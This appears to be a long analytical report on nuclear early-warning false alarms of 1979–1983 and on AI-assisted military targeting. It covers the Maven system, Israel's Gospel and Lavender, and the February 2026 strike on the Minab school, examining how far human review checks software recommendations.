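Real objects set off two of the four threat assessment conferences, and computers caused the other two. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. According to National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call woke William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and left him wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces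 fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays while NORAD was testing software on the computers it used for real warnings. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer. Their request was refused for lack of money, according to documents collected in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an account of the alarms by the National Security Archive, a private research institute.

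A duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference at once. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a report to Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not match the data they received directly from the sensors, and NORAD's staff noticed the same at about that time. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but working radars and satellites had detected none. Brown wrote that the conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while a short chronology, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight.

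By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command in a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president or Brown on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved. Brown found this reassuring, but promised to review the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft.

In a well-known story, Brzezinski is woken at 3 a.m. that day and told of 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. But staff doubted the alarm within a minute, which fits badly with the story, and Gates may have been describing a different night.

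NORAD's investigators never found out exactly what went wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD commander Hartinger (1980) reported to the Air Force chief of staff that nobody could reproduce the failure, and that it could have been a human error, a computer error or both. The Air Force then built the separate test facility. GAO, Congress's audit office, put the facility's cost at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

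### A failed component, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a circuit that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and never showed the false numbers. So the people responsible for judging an attack could not see the numbers that were alarming the other command posts.

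The fault first appeared on 28 May, when the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one at the reserve site showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later it lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) puts the night of 3 June together from declassified documents, which differ in places:

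| Time (US East Coast) | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed | The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference |
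| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | A command aircraft took off in the Pacific |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
| 2:57 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

Within three minutes of the first false number appearing, NORAD had correctly concluded that there was no attack, but the alert continued for another half hour. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, which is less time than the chain took to dismiss the false alarm.

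Hart and Goldwater write that everyone was already convinced the data were wrong by the last escalation, and that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this too generous, since the conference automatically triggered other actions, including preparations for the Pacific take-off. He suggests that a checklist option for a display that nobody trusts might have helped. The officer had no procedure for declaring a screen broken, so he used the one for escalating a threat.

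NORAD next installed a program to block false messages. It also ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. The program did not stop the messages, SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews again ran to their bombers and started the engines. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes. Podvig finds this delay hard to justify because everyone already knew the system was producing errors.

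GAO counts the 6 June incident as a fifth threat assessment conference, while the senators list only four. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, supports the senators' count because it places the incident below the level of such a conference.

The investigators blamed an integrated circuit worth less than 50 cents, but that explanation is incomplete. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, and Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. The message format was at least as much to blame. If NORAD had checked its lines with an ordinary test message, a faulty circuit would have produced gibberish that nobody could have read as an attack.

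NORAD afterwards changed the format and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending, along with software that compared each outgoing message with the original data. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack. Under the new rules, in most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's information with the direct sensor data. The comparison adds a little time at the start but could prevent a needless alert. GAO reports that NORAD also added an approval step, requiring its commander in chief to release every outgoing warning. This should stop false messages, but in a real attack it would use up some of the few minutes before a submarine-launched missile hit.

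### Petrov, September 1983

The best-known false alarm was Soviet. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how Stanislav Petrov began a 12-hour shift on the evening of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow where computers searched satellite data for American launches. During the night the system reported an attack by a few missiles, usually said to be five. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which resembled rocket exhaust.

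Petrov had less to go on than the Americans in 1980. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance, so waiting for a second sensor would have lost him several minutes. He relied largely on the reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This was sensible, but it works only when a false alarm doesn't look like a plausible attack. If the software had reported 500 launches, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

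Whether Petrov prevented a war is much less certain, because no one can know what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Most of what is known about that night comes from his own recollections. There is no particular reason to doubt them, though a semi-official Russian account places the incident in July. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it before anyone acted. Soviet planners also did not intend to launch on warning alone. The General Staff would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov's report still made a dangerous night safer, and it took courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

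### Whether independent confirmation stopped the false alarms

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because the people in it recognised the machine's error and prevented any irrevocable action. Brown drew the same conclusion from the 1979 and 1980 alarms. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

The sensor data partly support Senators Hart and Goldwater. Staff could check the false displays against satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty circuit, and these showed no attack. But the senators report that staff also disbelieved the displays because the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce and because different command posts saw different numbers. Both clues were lucky results of a random fault. If the circuit had sent the same believable number to every post, staff would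 have had only the sensor check.

Confirmation also came too late to stop the first response. Brown's later memo, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), explains why. In the 1950s and 1960s the US kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Better warning allowed SAC to keep them on the ground, but then it had to alert the crews at any sign of missiles, however doubtful, or risk losing the aircraft. Starting engines is easy to reverse and much safer than keeping nuclear bombs airborne. But the bombers now depended on the warning system, so a faulty circuit in Colorado could send crews running to them.

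The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a more general argument of this kind in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Engineers add backups because two independent devices rarely fail together. Sagan objects that each backup also complicates the system, so it can fail in unforeseen ways, and that supposedly independent parts often share a hidden weakness. In later work on redundancy, he adds that people check less carefully when they count on others to check too, and that organisations that feel safer take more risks.

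One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The US hastily turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to close a gap in its missile warning coverage. On 28 October, the radar's operators mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida, because someone had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, test data also caused a false alarm at NORAD.

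The line checks of 1980 fit Sagan's argument closely, since a feature meant to make the warning system more reliable generated the false warnings. The attempt to reproduce the fault also fits, because it caused a second alert. There is less evidence that people left the checking to each other. If anything, SAC relied on others too little, since it kept its crews in their aircraft after NORAD had ruled out an attack.

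His argument does not show that the US would have been safer with fewer sensors. If SAC officers had had only NORAD's messages, they would have had far less reason to doubt them. The direct sensor feeds helped because they bypassed the faulty equipment, but the line checks did harm because they were sent in the format of a real warning. An added safeguard therefore helps only if it cannot fail together with the thing it checks and its own failure does not look like an attack.

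Requiring two sensors to agree removes false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real attack, and any series of approvals has a similar drawback. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the duty officers, who had handled the bad data well, could have dealt with a real attack that followed it, perhaps from an enemy who had planted the data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

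Sagan also argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same errors could have gone much worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. This is hard to test, but the record gives little reason to dismiss it. Although none of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached a missile attack conference, all of them occurred on days when nobody had a specific reason to expect war. An officer who expects an attack may read an unclear display quite differently. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the known causes of its false reports, but that false reports had not stopped.

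## AI in target selection: the American Maven system and Israel's Gospel and Lavender

In 1980, NORAD's computers showed officers what the sensors had apparently detected and left all further decisions to them. The software that armed forces now use to choose targets also sorts information and makes recommendations. The best-known examples are the US military's Maven Smart System and two Israeli tools, the Gospel and Lavender. Most public knowledge of Maven comes from people who built, bought or used it, while accounts of the Israeli tools come mainly from anonymous soldiers and official denials.

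### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, after drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had for years recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 when its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The fullest public description of the resulting platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

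Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted communications and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. When computer-vision models find, for example, a rocket launcher in the images, they draw a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst confirms or rejects the label and, if the launcher seems worth attacking, nominates it as a target. Another program then ranks the weapons that could hit it, taking account of time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, and the request goes to whoever has the authority to approve it. The order is sent from the same screen, and analysts later store their damage assessment in the same system.

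Maven automates data collection, initial detection and the ranking of weapons. For the other steps, it displays information and relays people's decisions. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that the detection software can identify who is inside a building or determine whether a strike would be lawful. Analysts can recognise a launcher from above, but they often can't see what a building is used for, so they depend on the target record, as in the case of the Minab school.

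Much of the time saved had been spent on clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimates analysts spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

Large language models came later, starting with Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has been trying to replace since a dispute with the company in 2026. These models let an analyst query the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. Suggesting courses of action brings the software closer to the decision than marking a detection with a yellow box does.

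People still hold the formal right to decide. "AI is not making lethal decisions", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee. But Lyngaas points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", without specifying what is appropriate. A commander who approves a case in a second could therefore still claim to comply.

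### From one corps to every command

The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that has to deploy anywhere at short notice, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2020. General John Cogbill said in a speech covered by MeriTalk (2024) that the corps at first wanted only to use AI to find possible targets in images of a large area and pass them digitally to a unit that could shoot.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers and engineers improved Maven in 90-day rounds, each timed to fit an exercise. The exercises started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. The other services joined from 2021, and NATO members took part in 2023.

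US forces used Maven during the Kabul airlift of 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In September 2026 Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reported that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, were using it. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to every unit, including the reserves (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

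CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Most of them did not help build the software. Soldiers who had spent years testing it with its engineers knew when to turn an algorithm off, but a reservist with a new account and some training materials may not.

### The 20 people and the 2,000

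Probasco is also the source of the most repeated claim about Maven, that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study is about how the Pentagon managed to develop the software, and it deliberately omits operational details. It does not define "performance", so the comparison could refer to targets per hour, the time from detection to strike or something else. It gives no error rate for either cell. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, among civilians and against an enemy trying to hide, whereas the corps was firing at practice targets. The two headcounts may not cover the same work either, since at least 21 companies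 contributed software to the exercises and some sent engineers to sit with the soldiers.

By 2026 CSET, which published both of Probasco's studies, was describing a 20-person team "accomplishing" what had required 2,000. The staffing claim is plausible, since software could replace many of the 2,000 if most of them were collecting and passing on data. But it does not show that the 20 chose the right targets as often, and a smaller cell has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

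Little information about accuracy is public. In tests known by 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's own analysts, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images. The models have changed since, so these figures are out of date, but the Pentagon does not seem to have released newer ones. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, but supports this only by describing the system's functions, without any measurements.

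### Counting targets

Figures for speed are easier to find, though they measure different things. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran part of Project Maven, told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, that language models had made targeting five times as fast. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's account of the claim, computer vision had already raised the number of targets US forces hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) makes the much weaker claim that the system "process[es]" 5,000 targets a day.

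Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. Manson cites this figure in an interview with Tech Policy Press and adds that AI was not necessarily the reason for it, though her own reporting confirms that the command used Maven and Claude.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a day | Targets US forces can hit or process with language models | Unnamed NGA official |
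| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal | Army leaders |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations Maven can generate | NGA director Frank Whitworth |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | Central Command |
| Over 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets identified with Maven and bombed in Iran | Defense Department officials |
| 5,500 by 11 March 2026 | Targets struck in Iran | Admiral Brad Cooper, Central Command |

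If about 1,000 of the first 2,000 strikes came on the first day, the average for the next three days was about 330. That is far below 5,000, so something other than the software's speed must have limited the campaign, perhaps the number of aircraft or the supply of targets worth hitting. The first day is also a poor test of fast targeting. If Central Command followed anything like the ordinary air tasking cycle, which locks the target list early, it had chosen most of the first day's targets before the war started.

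The army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would leave a 20-person cell 72 seconds for each decision, even if nobody did anything else. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, came round to it, and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Manson doesn't claim that he is typical. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the corps and later led Central Command, says that more data also required more people to review and approve the targets.

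### What the Gospel and Lavender produce

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets, and Lavender deals with people. Israel's military, the IDF, says in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024) that the Gospel combines data from separate sources and points an analyst to objects that may be linked to an armed group. The IDF first used the system in an operation in 2021.

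Aviv Kochavi, then the chief of staff, later said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) rightly cautions that these are rates of target production, not of strikes. Kochavi's comparison also sets a year against a single day of war.

Lavender is harder to describe because the two sides disagree on what it is. According to Woodcock and Rehak, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), it scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on the probability that they belong or are close to a militant group, and anyone above an adjustable threshold becomes a target. The two researchers, a lawyer and a computer scientist, say that it uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software learns from examples of known members and treats everyone else as unknown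 rather than as a confirmed civilian. This method suits situations where nobody has a reliable list of civilians, but the lack of such a list also makes false alarms hard to measure. Lowering the threshold adds names that are less certain than those already on the list.

The Israeli military calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denies that the database is a list of people it may attack.

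### The testimony of 2024

The best-known account of how officers used Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. It is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

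One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, using the time to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours; at ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000. This check can catch a woman the software has marked, but not a man it has wrongly identified as a militant, which is presumably the most common error.

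The officers knew of such errors. According to Abraham's article, an internal check had found that about 10% of the people Lavender marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing, and the army accepted this. At that rate, the full list would include about 3,700 such people, but nobody outside the military has audited the rate, and it is unclear how many people on the list the military attacked. The figure also excludes civilians who died because they were near a correctly identified man. One officer, quoted by Common Dreams, defended the practice by saying, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target". He considered junior militants not worth the staff time.

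The third allegation is that the army relaxed its limits on civilian deaths. In the copy of the article on Green Social Thought, two sources say that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative whom Lavender marked, where it had earlier allowed none. For a senior commander, it several times authorised more than 100. People with the authority to do so, not software, set these limits. A higher limit lets through strikes that a lower one would have stopped or sent to someone more senior.

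David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that people should not jump to conclusions while Israel had given nobody independent access to its systems. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules. This is a fair objection to blaming the software for everything, but the software and the rules reinforce each other, since a permissive rule does more damage when it applies to tens of thousands of names.

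### The denial and the later evidence

According to the IDF's description, last updated in October 2026, an analyst independently examines the tool's suggestion and checks its basis. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target.

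The IDF described rules and the officers described practice, so the two accounts can both be partly true. An officer who glances at a file for 20 seconds has still, on paper, reviewed it. The IDF's description includes no review times, rejection rates or error rates. In an earlier statement on the Gospel, quoted by Northeast Herald, the IDF said the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. An officer who accepts every recommendation would also produce complete matches, so a match is reassuring only if the person identified the target independently.

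*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, presented new testimony in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew military term for expected civilian casualties. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that intelligence officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones. The officers say that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike.

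The film draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, but only some of its evidence is new. Abraham also wrote the 2024 article, and the directors state in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimony. Two other reporters provide more independent support. One of them, Sophia Goodfriend, wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and a third tool, Where's Daddy, which sends an alert when a target enters his family home. Her report corroborates the use of the tools, but not the 20-second figure.

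Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews with former intelligence personnel by Yaniv Kubovich of the newspaper Haaretz. Reservists who had never worked in intelligence joined the directorate that produced targets and searched for very junior Hamas members. This adds reviewers without necessarily adding review capacity. In another case, staff expected a strike on a Hamas commander in Jabalia to kill or wound about 100 people and escalated the decision to the chief of staff. He had the time and authority to stop the strike, but it went ahead.

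The military's ten-page reply to *NAZA* goes further than its earlier statements. Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* that the military denies AI has ever independently selected targets. It also denies that its directives ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and says the interviewees mostly saw only the early intelligence stage and speculated about the rest.

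That last objection has some force, since an intelligence officer may not know how often commanders turned targets down. But the later stages would not necessarily catch a mistaken identity. A commander can weigh the expected civilian deaths or choose a smaller bomb, but he usually has to rely on the intelligence staff to tell him whether the man in the house belongs to Hamas. If they are wrong, their error passes through every later approval. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Israeli military publications describe frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, but people who flee their homes make the same changes.

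### More time for judgement or more decisions

Defenders say such systems free people to think. Admiral Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions, and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. The IDF makes the same case for its tools. Critics reply that armies use the saved time for more targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the technology made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

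Cukor's estimate shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 20 people handle 100 targets in a ten-hour shift, spending 97% of their time gathering data. Suppose software then cuts the gathering to one minute per target and the number of staff stays the same.

| Targets per shift | Total time per target | Time left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 100, without software | 120 minutes | Under 4 minutes |
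| 100, with software | 120 minutes | 119 minutes |
| 1,000, with software | 12 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5,000, with software | 2.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

In this example the defenders are right up to about 2,600 targets a shift. Beyond that point, each target gets less thought than before. The inputs are invented or rough, but the dispute does depend on how far commanders raise the number of targets, which is their choice and not a property of the software. At the 20 seconds per target that the Israeli officer described, his unit would be well past the point where each target gets less thought. The 1,000 strikes on the first day in Iran might not have passed it, depending on how many people reviewed them and for how long.

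Both militaries could settle much of the question of how carefully people review the systems' suggestions with records they probably have, such as the number of suggestions, the time each reviewer spent and the share rejected at each stage. A low rejection rate could mean that the tool is good or that the reviewers are careless. To tell which, someone would have to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A second analyst who works from the raw intelligence, without seeing the recommendation, could show how often the first merely followed it.

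The error rate after strikes matters most and is the hardest to get, because someone independent has to establish who was killed and whether the target matched the description in the file. The IDF says its assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents. If it published its findings, including the step at which each error arose, outsiders could begin to distinguish errors caused by bad recommendations from those caused by hurried reviews or permissive rules.

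## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It had once been inside the base's perimeter, and the American target record still listed it as military.

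The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March but has not published its report. As of 22 November 2026, it had given no official cause for the strike, according to a summary of The Atlantic's reporting in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Public accounts of the decisions inside the US military come from unnamed officials. Some of Bloomberg's sources were directly involved in the investigation, and its article also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. CNN relied on people familiar with the targeting decisions. US officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report, according to a summary by Straight Arrow News.

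Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and Amnesty International counts 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 people in all. The Iranian news agency Fars, quoted in Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, gives 168 as the total number of dead, about 120 of them pupils. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, also reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. A total of 168 dead fits the other counts of children much better, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

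### How the school stayed on the target list

Publicly available information showed that the school was separate from the base. In satellite images from 2013, the two form one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Amnesty says the wall was built between 2013 and 2016, and Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that the building work was finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

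At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed. Bloomberg's sources say the analyst detected changes as early as 2019, almost seven years before the strike, and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting relies on. CNN's sources also describe a note in a separate tool that never reached the main database or the people making decisions. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so CNN's account may not be independent confirmation. Neither outlet reports whether the analyst could have corrected the target record or tried to.

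The record belonged to an ageing collection. CNN's sources name two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and its intended successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI. According to Aydogan (2026), who reported CNN's findings for the Turkish agency Anadolu, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated records of mobile and high-threat targets first, left fixed sites for later, and had not finished when the strikes began. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing a rocket launcher that has moved, but it did little to catch buildings whose use had changed.

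In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Central Command had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into the Maven targeting software with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such target lists, which includes judging how well each target serves the operation's aims. People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. They did not say how much of the judging the software did.

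Central Command then set the coordinates. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relates that people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The approval chain traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The published accounts do not reveal who approved this target, how long anyone looked at it, or whether anyone checked a recent image. If all of them trusted the target record, they all made the same error. For example, a lawyer relying on that record could correctly judge that an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target and still approve a strike on a school.

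### Missing warnings and ignored warnings

Bloomberg and CNN describe different failures where someone might have caught the mistake. Bloomberg's sources say some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. CNN's sources say the targeting systems already contained warnings of outdated records, which one source called "obviously old info," and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

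Both accounts can be true, because Bloomberg's sources describe the staff who worked with Maven, while CNN's describe the commanders who approved the results. The warnings may also have been of different kinds. An alert that a record has not been reviewed for years requires only a date. Noticing that an "IRGC facility" has a football pitch and a website requires comparing the record with other information, which the staff may have thought Maven did for them. The failures could also have reinforced each other, because a commander who believes that software has cross-checked everything may treat an old date as a formality. This last point is a guess that no source reports.

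The accounts would be hard to reconcile if the alerts had appeared in Maven, where the staff say they expected to see them. Aydogan places the alerts in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", while Straight Arrow News describes warnings in the targeting systems and names MIDB and MARS as the source of the old intelligence. Neither makes clear whether the alerts carried over into Maven with the records. If they didn't, the staff saw a record with no warning, while the commanders, or someone advising them, saw one marked as old. The systems' logs should show whether the alerts carried over, and the investigators presumably have those logs.

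The right fix depends on whether commanders saw the alerts. If the alerts got lost between two systems, connecting them would help. If commanders saw the alerts and went ahead, more alerts would change little. A rule that nobody may approve a record beyond a certain age until someone has checked a recent image would do more, provided that commanders could not waive it as easily as they set aside the alerts.

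Such a rule takes time to follow. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried an age warning and an analyst needs an hour to compare a record with a new image. The checks would keep 20 analysts busy for three ten-hour days. These numbers are invented, and a site hidden under a roof would take longer. But the US and Israel decided when to begin the war, so they set the deadline themselves. The commanders' haste is easier to understand if most records carried the warning, because they then couldn't use it to pick out the few targets that were wrong. They would then have had much the same problem as a bank analyst whose alerts are nearly all false. An analyst could still have sorted the list further, for example by checking buildings in towns first.

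### The civilian-harm staff

Until 2025, people whose job was to look for civilians might also have reviewed a Central Command target. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified its target. Under a 2022 action plan, the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training, and placed specialists with the commands. These specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and work out ways to strike that are less dangerous to civilians.

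About 200 people once worked on this, about 30 of them at the centre, according to ProPublica's reporting as summarised by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They attributed this partly to the cuts, which had left only one specialist, and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. The review had become routine in recent years but had never been compulsory. A voluntary check is easy to drop in a hurry because nobody has to sign for skipping it.

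It is uncertain whether the old team would have saved the school, and the officials don't claim that it would have. A specialist who starts from a map of civilian life doesn't depend on the target record in the way the other reviewers do, and should find a school with its own entrance and website relatively easily. However, if a review takes two hours, 1,000 targets require 2,000 hours, which is 20 ten-hour days for a team of ten or 200 for one person. Even the full team would have had to choose which targets to examine, and it might not have chosen a building recorded as part of a naval base.

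The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reviewed the whole programme in May 2026. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the Center of Excellence. These findings about the programme do not establish what went wrong at Minab, but they suggest that the cuts weakened the audit step as well as the check before a strike, because it is harder to compare incidents and find repeated mistakes without a shared store of data.

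### Palantir's reply

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data fed into the software or for finding flaws in the intelligence. It added that there was no evidence that Maven was to blame for the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

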